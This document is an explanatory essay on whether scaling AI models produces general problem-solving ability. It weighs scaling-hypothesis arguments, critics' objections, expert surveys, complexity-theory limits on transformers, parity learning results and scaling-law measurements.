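# Whether scaling AI models produces general problem-solving ability without work aimed at difficult tasks

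## The claim, the objection and the counterargument

Scaling, in artificial intelligence (AI), means giving a model more parameters, training data or computing power. Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Some researchers expect that enough scaling will produce general problem-solving ability, which is the ability to solve many kinds of problems, including kinds that nobody prepared the system for. Much of the field calls a system with this ability artificial general intelligence (AGI), though definitions vary.

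Critics answer that there is no reason to expect scaling to produce general problem-solving ability unless somebody also works on what makes difficult tasks difficult. A common reply is that nobody can reliably predict which tasks will be difficult for a machine. A lot of money is at stake. Fortune (2025) reported that forecasts from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic that AGI will arrive soon help to justify hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on computing hardware and the energy to run it.

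### How developers train a current model

Training starts with pretraining, its broadest stage. Developers collect a very large body of text, much of it from the internet, and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeats this across the whole collection.

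Researchers track progress by the loss, or prediction error. The loss for a single token is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. This is one bit if the probability was one half, and about ten bits if it was one in a thousand. A model's overall loss is the average over a large sample of text. A scaling law is an equation, fitted to the losses of models of several sizes, that predicts how this average falls as parameters, data and computing power grow. *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) says that the improvement is predictable but the returns diminish, so continued scaling requires exponentially greater resources. A scaling law does not itself predict whether a model with a given loss can prove a theorem or repair a large program, and most of the dispute is about how loss relates to such abilities.

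GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, is the usual example of what pretraining alone can do. It had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as its predecessor GPT-2, and OpenAI trained it only to predict internet text. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern listed arithmetic, translation, anagrams and analogy questions from American college entrance tests among the tasks it could do after a user typed in a few examples.

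After pretraining, current models often go through mid-training on a narrower selection of data with, for instance, more mathematics and program code. Developers then fine-tune the model on examples of good answers, ask people to compare its answers, and train it further to give the kind they prefer. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, or AAAI (2025), a professional body for AI researchers, noted in a report on the future of the field that thousands of people provide this feedback and that the cost of employing them is a major bottleneck for scaling.

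Reinforcement learning on checkable answers avoids that bottleneck. The model attempts a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a calculation with a known result or code with tests, and training rewards it when the attempt passes. Developers can repeat this as often as their computing power and stock of problems allow. After training, they can also apply inference compute, the computing power a model uses while it works on a problem. The model may write a long chain of thought (intermediate steps) before answering, or make many attempts from which a checker picks one.

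Gwern's essay repeats a comparison by the computer scientist Yann LeCun, in which learning from raw data is the cake, learning from labelled examples is the frosting and reinforcement learning is the cherry on top. Those proportions were roughly right in 2020. Developers have since put far more computing power into reinforcement learning, so the word "scaling" no longer refers to a single activity.

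### What "scaling alone" can mean

"Scaling alone" should mean scaling a general training method without choosing data, rewards or design for particular hard tasks, but people use the phrase for claims of very different strength.

On the pretraining-only reading, scaling means using more parameters and more text, and training the model only to predict the next token. A general-method reading also includes reinforcement learning, inference compute and anything else that improves with computing power and applies to many tasks. The loosest reading excludes only design for a particular task, so a new architecture or learning algorithm would still count. Someone can consistently reject the pretraining-only claim and accept the other two.

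Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that seventy years of AI research show that general methods that use computation eventually outperform methods that build in human knowledge, "and by a large margin". He reasoned that the price of computation falls exponentially, yet researchers tend to work as if the amount available to them were fixed. They therefore try to improve their programs by adding human knowledge, which helps until somebody with a simpler method and much more computing power overtakes them. In chess, for example, the methods that defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive, deep search. Sutton recalled that this dismayed the many researchers who had tried to exploit a human understanding of the game.

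Supporters of large language models (LLMs, the text-predicting systems behind products such as ChatGPT) often cite this essay, but Richard Sutton, who wrote it, thinks LLMs are a dead end. He discussed this view with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel in 2025. In the episode's notes, *Richard Sutton* (2025), Patel reconstructs the argument that LLMs cannot learn on the job, so however far developers scale them, continual learning will require a new architecture. This argument is compatible with the essay, which defended general methods as a class without claiming that any particular one would succeed.

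Deep Blue, the machine that beat Kasparov at chess, relied on search, which is a general method. But it ran on special hardware and software, and its builders designed it only to play chess. Its win supports the view that computing power beats hand-coded expertise within a task, but offers much less support for the view that computing power produces a system that can go from one task to another.

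Reinforcement learning on checkable answers is currently hard to classify as either scaling or work aimed at difficult tasks. The training method is general, but somebody has to assemble the problems, and developers choose mathematics and programming partly because those problems are hard and a program can check the answers. Two observers may agree about what the resulting model can do but disagree about whether scaling was enough, because they define scaling differently. One may conclude that it was, since more computing power improved the model, while the other may count only larger pretraining, which did not produce the same ability on its own.

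### Why scale might be enough

*The Bitter Lesson* argues from history and doesn't explain how a larger model would come to solve problems that a smaller one cannot. Gwern's essay attempts to explain this with the scaling hypothesis. In Gwern's statement of it, intelligence consists of simple neural units and learning algorithms applied to diverse experience at a sufficient scale. On this view, training on enough varied material produces general ability without a separate module for reasoning or planning.

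Gwern's proposed mechanism is a competition between memorising the data and learning the rule behind it. A large network contains, in effect, a vast number of smaller sub-models that fit the data in different ways. Early in training, the ones that memorise pieces of the data or rely on superficial features do best, because they are the quickest to learn. For example, a network can probably store tens of thousands of solved sums in the space it would need to encode the procedure for adding, so for a small collection of sums the lookup table is the smaller solution. But internet text contains far more arithmetic than a table of that size can hold. A memorising sub-model would have to keep growing, and training tends to favour simpler solutions. After enough examples, Gwern argues, the simplest sub-model that still predicts the data accurately "just is arithmetic".

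Gwern applies the same reasoning to how a model learns new tasks. If the text contains countless small, slightly different tasks, learning each one separately becomes impractical, and a general procedure for picking up new tasks becomes more efficient. That would explain why GPT-3 could follow a pattern from a few examples, although OpenAI did not design it to do so. CoinRun, a video game with automatically generated levels, provides some evidence from outside language. Agents trained on hundreds of levels learned those levels one by one and got worse at others, while agents trained on thousands began to solve levels they had never seen.

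Gwern called the underlying questions "heavily debated" and offered the mechanism as a suggestion, so it is best to treat it as a hypothesis with a few good illustrations. The mechanism also depends on the training data, because memorising becomes less efficient than learning a rule only where the data contain many varied instances of that rule. Elementary arithmetic easily meets this condition. A proof technique that appears in a dozen papers may not, and a lookup table could then remain the more efficient option however large the model grows. Gwern also stressed that the problems have to be hard and rich enough to force a network past easy answers. If hard problems happen to be in text that developers gathered for other reasons, training on them is still scaling alone. But once developers look for hard problems to add, they are doing the targeted work on difficulty that the critics asked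 for, which means choosing training problems, rewards, tools or designs because of what makes a class of tasks hard.

Gwern did not hold the purest version of the claim either. He asked himself whether GPT was part of AGI and answered that it was a big part but "not the whole picture".

### Why lower prediction error may not be enough

Some critics say that scaling will fail. Others make a narrower objection that is harder to answer. They accept that scaling laws hold, but point out that a lower average error does not by itself imply solutions to hard problems. Anyone who expects such solutions therefore needs to explain how a model will reach them.

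The blogger nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*, set out the reasoning of the scaling enthusiasts in order to find where it could break. In outline it runs:

1. More computing power and data will keep lowering the loss, without new ideas.
2. The loss could go on falling until only the true randomness of text remains. It could also stop earlier, when the only patterns left are too hard for the models.
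3. A model that captured every pattern in text would have a large share of all human abilities, since text includes advanced textbooks, arguments between leading economists and translations between any two languages that linguists know.
4. The gains in ability arrive soon enough to matter.

There was little evidence either way on step 2, and nost added that nobody would know "how hard is 'too hard'" in any case. The draft nevertheless accepts the first three steps and rejects the fourth. Scaling laws are important if a model needs ten times more resources to become noticeably more capable, but irrelevant if it needs a hundred successive tenfold increases, even though steps 1 to 3 may be entirely true. The abilities that people care about might all depend on the last small reduction in loss before the limit set by the randomness of text.

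Average loss can hide large changes in a model's ability to solve hard problems. Suppose that one token in every hundred thousand is the decisive step in a hard argument, and that a new model cuts its loss on those tokens from ten bits to one. That would be a huge gain in problem-solving, but the average loss would fall by only 0.00009 bits, which would be hard to see on a scaling curve. The average can also drop visibly without such a gain, because a model has become better at names, dates and house style. Gwern had the same doubt before GPT-3, and nost quotes him on it. He found the case for learning intelligence from text logically impeccable but unconvincing, because many algorithms are universal in theory yet would need computers larger than the universe. The improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 changed his mind.

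The argument therefore depends heavily on that improvement, and nost questioned how well it had been measured. On most of the tasks in OpenAI's comparison, GPT-3 did about as well as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that researchers had fine-tuned for each task, often with more examples than GPT-3 saw. The draft also draws on experiments in French-to-English translation by another blogger, janus. When GPT-3 failed without examples, it often did not attempt a translation at all, and the examples seemed to help mainly by making clear that the user wanted one. A larger model's higher score can therefore reflect improvement both in solving the task and in guessing which task the user has in mind.

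Parts of the draft are outdated. Its author published it unfinished, no longer endorsed all of it, and added a note about early results on a large collection of tasks, some of which showed sudden improvement at around 100 billion parameters. The forecast that larger models would remain weak at abstract reasoning now looks wrong, given how much models have since improved in mathematics and programming. But developers achieved this with reinforcement learning and inference compute as well as larger pretraining, so we can't infer from the failed forecast how much pretraining would have achieved without them. The gap at step 4 is logical, and this progress does not close it.

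The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) gave another reason for caution about Gwern's mechanism in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*. Deep-learning systems are prone to shortcut learning, in which they pick up statistical associations that produce correct answers on familiar data but fail when the situation changes. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that a model has found the underlying rule. Mitchell also recalled the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's old complaint that people treat every success on a narrow task as a first step towards general intelligence. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon.

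### Who holds the objection now

LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave the best-known version of the objection in early 2025. He said that nobody will reach human-level AI by "just scaling up LLMs", as Fortune reported. This leaves open the possibility that scaling another kind of system would work. The psychologist Gary Marcus has argued for years that neural networks need to be combined with symbolic methods, which represent rules and variables explicitly. His objection is broader than LeCun's, because adding computing power without changing the design would not supply the missing symbolic component. Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, objects to how the field has spent its effort. He told New Scientist that large investments in scaling without comparable work on understanding "always seemed to me to be misplaced", as quoted in TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing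 AGI with more compute is a losing strategy*.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, helped build the models that made scaling famous. In an interview with Patel in November 2025, however, he described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and said that another age of research was beginning. The Decoder (2025) reported his view that the field needs fundamental research again instead of ever-larger models, and that models must learn more efficiently, as people do. Two days after that report, he clarified that current methods would keep producing improvements and would not stall, but that "something important" would still be missing. His view is close to nost's, that scaling produces real progress but may not lead to general ability.

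The figure that journalists quote most often on this question comes from a survey of 475 respondents that AAAI ran for its 2025 report. According to Brookings, a Washington think tank, 76% rated it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce general intelligence. "Current AI approaches" covers more than language models and more than pretraining, and AAAI took the result to suggest doubts about whether current machine-learning paradigms are sufficient.

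Commentators have narrowed the question in different ways. Brookings presented the 76% figure as doubt about systems that predict the next word. TechSpot paraphrased the question as being about adding computing power and data to current models. The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, limited it to language models. A respondent could have answered "unlikely" with any of these readings in mind, or because robotics seemed neglected, so the 76% cannot be attributed to a single interpretation of what scaling alone means.

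It is also unclear how many people the 76% covers. The AAAI survey had 475 respondents, of whom 67% gave academia as their main affiliation, 19% worked in corporate research and about 20% were students. Respondents could choose which topics to answer. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% those on robots and other embodied systems, so the 76% very likely describes a self-selected part of the 475. Among those who answered the reasoning questions, 61.8% thought that symbolic techniques must make up at least half of any system that reasons at a human level, which hints that many of them found current approaches lacking in such techniques. The panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when large-scale reinforcement learning on checkable answers was only just becoming part of the "current" approach.

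The results of such surveys also depend on phrasing and timing. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews several of them and finds that framing the questions differently substantially changes the answers. It also notes that the median year by which researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving moved from 2060 in a 2022 survey to 2047 in a 2023 survey. The AAAI result is decent evidence that the objection is mainstream among academic researchers, but poor evidence about whether it is correct.

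### Difficult for whom?

The objection assumes that we know which problems are hard. The best-known reason to doubt this is in Mitchell's paper, which lists "Easy things are easy and hard things are hard" as the second of four fallacies. People judge a task's difficulty by how it feels to them. They can make sense of a scene or walk down a crowded pavement without apparent effort, so they expect these tasks to be simple for a machine, while chess and advanced mathematics seem to require the most intelligence. The reverse has often been true for machines, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. Mitchell's explanation is that we are largely unconscious of the complexity of our own thought.

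Experts make the mistake as well. Mitchell cites the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng, who suggested in 2016 that AI could soon automate almost any mental task that takes a person less than a second. Researchers at Google DeepMind described the board game Go as one of "the most challenging of domains", and Mitchell asks, "Challenging for whom?" Marcus had pointed out that charades, which most children can play, requires acting, language and an understanding of what other people are thinking, and was much harder for AI than Go.

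Mitchell was explaining why people are too optimistic about AI, and she left open whether more layers and more data could ever produce real understanding. Defenders of scaling argue that if human intuition about difficulty is this unreliable, critics are relying on the same faulty intuition when they say that planning or original mathematics is beyond a scaled-up model. One of Mitchell's own examples gives the defenders some support. She listed carrying on a conversation among the hardest challenges for machines, and chatbots became fluent at it within a few years.

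*Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a report on a workshop that Mitchell opened, describes the fallacy as assuming that what is subjectively difficult for us is also difficult in some objective sense. This description doesn't specify the objective sense, which could mean two things. Together with the subjective sense, that gives "hard" three meanings, which arguments about scaling often confuse.

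A problem's difficulty for people is how much time, skill or training they need to solve it. Its difficulty for models is how often models fail when they attempt it. Its computational complexity is how fast the steps or memory needed to solve it grow with its size, regardless of who or what solves it. Go shows how much these three measures can differ. The game is very difficult for people, and professionals train from childhood. It was also very difficult for machines until 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players, but it no longer is. Go's computational complexity did not change, and the number of steps that perfect play requires still grows exponentially with the size of the board. AlphaGo avoided this problem by playing very well, but not perfectly, on a board of fixed size.

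Of the meanings of difficulty, difficulty for models matters most to the claim about scaling. It is also the least stable, because it depends on which models are used, how they were trained and how much inference compute they have. Calling a task "hard" because models fail at it makes the difficulty sound permanent, when the failure was observed in particular models at a particular time.

If we cannot judge how difficult a task is for models by looking at it, the critic has no basis for saying that a problem obviously needs special work. The defender's claim that "scale will handle this" has the same weakness, because it is also a judgement about difficulty for models and usually relies on the same intuitions. Expert opinion does not settle the disagreement. In 2025, a forecasting panel estimated the chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of open questions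 in mathematics, by 2040. One quarter of the experts put it at 81% and another quarter at 30%, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*.

The counterargument therefore works against overconfident critics but is a poor defence of the claim. It does not answer the careful objection, because a critic can point out a missing step without any view about which tasks are hard. It does weaken the case for the critics' remedy of targeted work. If nobody can pick the hard tasks in advance, developers will mostly have to train a model, see where it fails and work on that.

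The counterargument is also too strong if it means that nobody can know anything about difficulty beforehand. Mitchell's examples concern intuition, but there are other ways to judge difficulty. A model's failures on one set of problems may predict its failures on similar ones. For some problems, there are proofs about how many steps a solution takes. If a model's design prevents it from carrying out that many steps before it answers, no amount of training data will enable it to solve the problem.

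## What mathematics says about model size and hard problems

A model can fail at a hard problem because its design does not allow enough steps, because training did not find the right parameters, or because it makes a mistake somewhere in a long solution. Mathematicians have proved results about each kind of failure, and scaling helps with some much more than with others.

### What a model can compute before it answers

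Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, the model uses a mechanism called attention to bring information from other positions to each token's position, then does a small calculation on the result. During training, it can do this for all positions at the same time, so developers can spread the work over thousands of chips. But a model with 80 layers has only 80 successive stages of computation before it produces the next token, whether the input is one sentence or a whole book.

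Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, turned this observation into a theorem. They considered a transformer that has a fixed number of layers, answers immediately, and stores each number in about log n bits for an input of n tokens, which is enough to point to any position in the input. They proved that such a transformer can only solve problems in a class that complexity theorists call TC0.

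TC0 is the class of problems solvable by circuits of simple gates in which the number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length and the longest path from input to output stays the same length for any input. Each gate counts how many of its inputs are on and compares the count with a threshold. TC0 therefore contains the problems that a very wide but shallow parallel computer can solve. David Chiang's *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extended the TC0 limit on transformers to numerical precision far beyond anything practical, so storing numbers more exactly would not remove it.

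Multiplication and sorting are in TC0. The problems that seem to lie outside it have steps that each depend on the one before. Suppose five different cups stand in a row and the input is a long list of swaps. Each swap is easy, but nobody knows a shallow circuit that gives the final order for lists of any length. Merrill and Sabharwal's own examples include solving systems of linear equations and some kinds of planning.

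The proof that these problems lie outside TC0 is conditional, so the most we can say is that they seem to. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) notes that it is still an open question whether TC0 contains every problem a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Most complexity theorists expect that TC0 does not contain them all.

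More training data cannot remove the limit, because data only change the values of the parameters and the theorem covers all possible values. Adding parameters without adding layers does not remove it either. But the theorem concerns inputs of unlimited length, and a larger model may be able to handle every input it receives in practice. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) show in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that for problems like the cups, the number of layers has to grow only with the logarithm of the input length, so adding a fixed number of layers multiplies the length a model can handle. Their construction handles inputs of up to 107 symbols with 32 layers and about 440,000 symbols with 80. Making the layers wider is much less efficient, since the width would have to grow faster than any fixed power of the input length. Two models with the same number of parameters can therefore have very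 different limits. When Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers on such problems, the depth the models needed closely matched the theory.

### What a chain of thought adds

A model that writes intermediate tokens and reads them back passes through all its layers again for every token. This breaks an assumption of the theorem, as the 2022 paper noted. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, then worked out how much a model gains from a given number of intermediate tokens.

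| Intermediate tokens for an input of length n | What the model can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | At most slightly more, with no known problem where it helps |
| About n | Tracking problems such as the cups as well |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

The proof has the transformer imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a long tape. Each intermediate token records one step of the machine. To find the symbol at the machine's current position, the transformer adds up the past movements, then uses attention to look up what the machine wrote the last time it was there. In the cup problem, the model can write down the new order after every swap, so a list of 10,000 swaps requires more writing but no more layers.

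The construction uses an idealised form of attention and a small change to the standard design. Kolaitis and Sengupta list a 2026 result showing that transformers with softmax attention, the kind real models use, can simulate any Turing machine if the chain can be any length.

These theorems favour the broader reading of "scaling alone", which counts inference compute as scaling, over the pretraining-only reading, because a longer chain of thought lets a model of fixed depth solve new classes of problems. But this can take a lot of compute. An algorithm that takes n³ steps needs a billion of them for an input of length 1,000, and Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledged that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of steps is probably impractical. Some problems also remain out of reach with any realistic amount of compute. Satisfiability, for example, asks whether some assignment of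 true and false makes a logical formula true, and most researchers believe that no method can solve every case in polynomial time. That would limit people and conventional computers as much as language models.

### What a model can learn from answers alone

The chain-of-thought theorems show that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them. The standard example of how large that gap can be is parity, the problem of deciding whether the number of ones in a string of bits is even. A shallow threshold circuit can compute parity, so a lack of depth does not explain why it is hard to learn.

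Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, studied a version of the parity problem in which only some of the bits count and the model has to discover which. If 32 of 64 bits count, there are about 1.8 billion billion possible subsets. The model is trained on random strings with the correct answers. A guess that is wrong about even one bit matches those answers only half the time, so getting closer to the right subset produces no improvement for training to follow.

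Ordinary training improves a model gradually by calculating, averaged over many examples, which small change to each parameter would reduce the error. For parity, this average is almost the same whichever subset is correct, and the difference shrinks exponentially as the strings get longer. Kim and Suzuki proved that if the averages contain a little noise, chosen in the least helpful way, a training method that relies on them cannot do meaningfully better than guessing within a realistic number of updates. The result covers any model whose gradients (the calculated changes) stay within a polynomial bound, so a larger transformer alone doesn't avoid it.

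They then supplied intermediate steps. The 32 relevant bits form 16 pairs, the 16 results form 8 pairs, and so on, which makes 31 small parity problems. For each problem at the first level, the model only has to find the right two bits out of 64, from 2,016 possible pairs. With the correct intermediate results available during training, a one-layer transformer can provably learn the task in a single update.

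Kim and Suzuki ran their experiments on 100,000 strings of 64 bits. A model trained only on answers learned nothing, even with several layers. A model given correct intermediate results solved the problem. A third model generated its own steps, which were compared with the correct ones during training. Its steps improved, but its final answers did not, because a mistake at one level spoils every level above it. The answers improved once Kim and Suzuki added a check that blocked later steps until the model had learned the earlier ones.

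Parity is an artificial problem that theorists use because it gives no credit for nearly right answers, while most natural tasks give some. Parity is also hard only for certain methods. Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving simultaneous equations, finds the subset from roughly as many examples as there are bits, because it combines examples instead of averaging over them. This method fails if some of the answers are wrong. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) gives the running time of the best known algorithm for parity with such noise, which is still close to exponential in the number of bits.

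Intermediate steps help with far more than parity. According to results cited in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), a model can efficiently learn any yes-or-no function that a computer can efficiently compute, if the training data include a sufficiently detailed chain of thought. Pretraining text contains many solutions with the steps written out, and scaling alone may be enough for similar problems. For other problems, somebody has to write the steps or a model has to discover them.

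Reinforcement learning on checkable answers can discover solutions, but it can only reward a correct solution after the model has produced one. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) tests this on a chain of small parities. The probability that a model produces a completely correct chain by chance is exponentially small, so ordinary reinforcement learning almost never has a correct solution to reward. Revealing part of the solution and leaving the rest to the model makes the problem learnable.

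A model that has learned from intermediate steps may not need to write them out afterward. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves that training in stages can teach a transformer with log₂ k layers to compute the parity of k bits (five layers for 32 bits). Without supervision of the intermediate steps, no method of the same general type can learn the task from a polynomial number of examples and updates.

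The parity result is the best mathematical support for the critics' demand for work aimed at difficult tasks, because the same kind of model fails or succeeds depending on whether someone has broken the problem down. It doesn't show how many of the problems people care about are like parity.

### How errors add up over many steps

Even a model that has learned every step may not complete a long solution. Suppose a solution takes n steps, all of them have to be correct, and the model gets each one right with probability p, regardless of what happened before. The chance that the whole solution is correct is then pⁿ. For a solution of 100 steps, that is about 37% when p = 0.99 and about 90% when p = 0.999.

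This formula gives a reason to expect a lot from scaling, although people often use it to argue that language models cannot handle long tasks. Setting pⁿ equal to one half gives n = ln 0.5 / ln p, the number of steps a model has an even chance of completing without error. That number is about 69 for a model that gets each step right 99% of the time, about 693 at 99.9%, and about 6,931 at 99.99%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this relation to show that progress that looks negligible on short questions can greatly lengthen the tasks a model completes. This helps only if scaling raises the accuracy of each step, which cannot be determined from the formula.

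The formula also assumes that errors are independent. A model that misunderstands one problem in a hundred from the start, gets every step of it wrong, and solves the other 99 perfectly has an average accuracy of 99% per step. But it completes 99% of its 100-step problems, not the 37% the formula predicts. Arbuzov, Dong and Bei (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that real errors are somewhat like this. In the measurements they cite, only 5% to 10% of tokens really depend on distant context, so reliability over a long text depends on a few decisive points. Dependence between errors can also lower reliability. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites experiments in which a model's later accuracy fell after researchers inserted wrong outputs into its earlier work.

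Checking and correcting change the calculation more fundamentally, because an early error no longer has to ruin the result. Let q be the chance that a step introduces an error into correct work, and r the chance that a step finds and repairs an existing error. If c is the chance that the work is correct at a given moment, then c settles where new errors and repairs balance:

c × q = (1 − c) × r, which gives c = r / (q + r).

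With q = 0.01 and r = 0.2, the work is correct about 95% of the time after either 100 or 10,000 steps. Under the original formula, the chance of success after 10,000 steps is practically zero.

Some errors cannot be repaired, such as sending a confidential file to the wrong person. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* therefore uses a model in which an uncorrected error can become a permanent failure. In this model, the chance of success falls as the task gets longer, at a rate that depends mainly on how reliably the system finds and repairs its mistakes. Mistakes are easier to find and repair in program code with good tests than in the choice of a research question. Low accuracy per step therefore does not prove that long tasks are impossible, although measurements such as those in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Scarpino, Barabási and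 colleagues, 2026) show that success falls as problems get harder.

Models can also fail without accumulating errors, because they lack information. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) argues that every task has a ceiling on reliability, which depends on how much of the uncertainty about the right output a model can resolve from the information it has. Scaling can't raise that ceiling, though extra context can. This mainly limits performance on underspecified tasks, since a fully stated equation determines its solution even when the solution is hard to find.

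### Theories that favour scaling

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) provides the most direct theoretical support for scaling. It assumes that a network's knowledge and skills come in separate chunks, called quanta, that the network learns the most frequently used quanta first, and that their frequencies follow a power law. For example, the second most common skill might be used a quarter as often as the most common one, the third a ninth as often, and the kth 1/k² as often.

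A model that has learned the n most common skills makes avoidable errors only on tokens that need one of the others. If the frequency of the kth most common skill is proportional to 1/k², the remaining skills account for a share of tokens roughly proportional to 1/n, so a model with twice as many skills has about half as much avoidable loss. Average loss therefore follows a smooth scaling law, even though models learn each skill suddenly. These sudden gains would also explain emergent abilities.

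Michaud and colleagues confirmed the prediction on toy datasets. They then used the gradients of language models to group the models' predictions by the skill they seemed to rely on, and tentatively found that the frequencies of these skills roughly followed the expected power law. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that Michaud and colleagues' model accurately predicts how loss falls with the number of parameters but usually underestimates how quickly it falls as training continues.

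If this theory is right, developers do not need to know which skills are hard, because a larger model will keep acquiring rarer ones. But it also suggests that a skill needed only in advanced mathematics may be so rare in the training data that no affordable model learns it unless developers deliberately add more advanced mathematics. The theory assumes that a model can learn any skill that comes up often enough in training, but learning parity from answers alone is a counterexample.

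Hard problems usually require several skills at once, and a model cannot have seen every combination in training. With 1,000 skills, there are more than 8 trillion combinations of five, far more than the number of passages in a training collection. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) analyzes this problem by assuming that the scaling laws hold and that each passage draws on a random handful of skills. As loss falls, errors become rarer across passages. Because the skills are mixed at random, this improvement must extend to most combinations, including ones that never appeared in training. In this analysis, competence at combinations emerges at essentially the same rate as competence at the individual skills.

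This is a real argument that scaling alone can produce general ability, because it explains how a model could handle something new. But it relies heavily on the random mixing of skills. If a proof needs a combination unlike anything people usually write, good average performance across passages is weak evidence that the model can handle it. The theory also concerns combinations of skills that already occur in the text, and some hard problems may require a skill that is absent from it.

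### A claimed proof that human-like AI is intractable

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) made a much broader claim against learning from data. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, they wrote that they had formally proved that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable".

Van Rooij and colleagues imagined an engineer working under ideal conditions, who can draw as many examples as she likes of situations and how people behave in them. Her task is to find a program, no longer than a given limit, that behaves appropriately in new situations noticeably more often than chance. This seems a low bar for human-like intelligence. In a second problem, a source produces strings with yes-or-no labels. Either some short, efficient program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing,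 and the task is to tell which. Other work had shown that this second problem is intractable. An efficient learning method that always succeeded at the engineer's task could be used to solve it efficiently, so van Rooij and colleagues concluded that no such method exists.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replied that the argument starts with data about human behaviour, but its proof requires a method that works for any data a computer can efficiently generate. Theorists have long known that some of those data are unlearnable. Nobody has shown that this is true of data about human behaviour, which have a great deal of structure. For instance, a record of human chess moves reflects the rules of chess.

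Guerzhoy also showed that the same proof would lead to false conclusions about other tasks. If we replace human behaviour with the labelled photographs in ImageNet, a well-known image collection, the proof would imply that learning to classify them is intractable, although neural networks learned to do it years ago. It would even rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones.

The reply succeeds against the proof as it stands. Guerzhoy did not claim to have shown that human-like AI is possible, and he said a repaired proof would have to define "human-like" precisely, characterise the data mathematically, and allow for learning methods whose built-in assumptions happen to suit those data. He also considered a repair based on the complicated algorithms that people can carry out. People usually carry these out with pen and paper, and if the data include what they write down, learning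 may become easier, as it does for parity.

Even a successful repair would not clearly help the critics of scaling, because the theorem concerns learning from examples in general. It would also count against much of the targeted training they recommend.

### What worst-case results can show about ordinary tasks

Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling one satisfiability problem intractable because satisfiability is intractable in general. If every condition in the formula involves only two variables, a simple method solves the problem quickly. Engineers who check chip designs rely on satisfiability programs every day, because the formulas they meet are rarely the worst cases. A delivery company will accept a route 2% longer than the shortest one. A worst-case theorem is relevant to such work only if the cases that come up are hard, are large enough for the limit to apply, and require exact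 answers.

The same caution applies to encouraging theorems. For every polynomial-time problem, some setting of a transformer's parameters lets it solve the problem using chain of thought, but an ordinary training run may never reach that setting. Kolaitis and Sengupta say that relating such results to the behaviour of trained models is a central challenge.

The theorems are most useful when a task closely resembles the formal problem. Suppose a company wants a model to read a log of a million changes to a database and immediately state the final contents. The developers can predict before training that the model will have difficulty, because the task is a larger version of the cup problem. They can also predict that training on more text of the same kind will not remove the limit, but that letting the model write down intermediate states or run a short program probably will. There is no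 comparable analysis for writing a good legal argument or finding a new drug, because nobody has stated those tasks precisely enough to prove anything about them.

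## Measurements on models that differ mainly in size

The most direct test of scaling alone is to train models of several sizes on the same data with the same method and compare what they can do. Researchers have run many such comparisons since 2020. Larger models consistently predict text better, but it is much less clear when better prediction lets them solve problems that smaller models could not.

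### How slowly loss falls

The measurements that made scaling laws famous came from OpenAI. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. When they chose the best model size for each amount of computing power and had enough data, the loss followed a simple formula:

L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

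Here C is the computing power spent on training and C₀ is a constant. Ten times as much computing power multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, an 11% fall. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much computing power. The exponents for parameters and data were slightly larger (0.076 and 0.095), so halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many parameters or 1,500 times as much data, as long as nothing else limited the model's performance.

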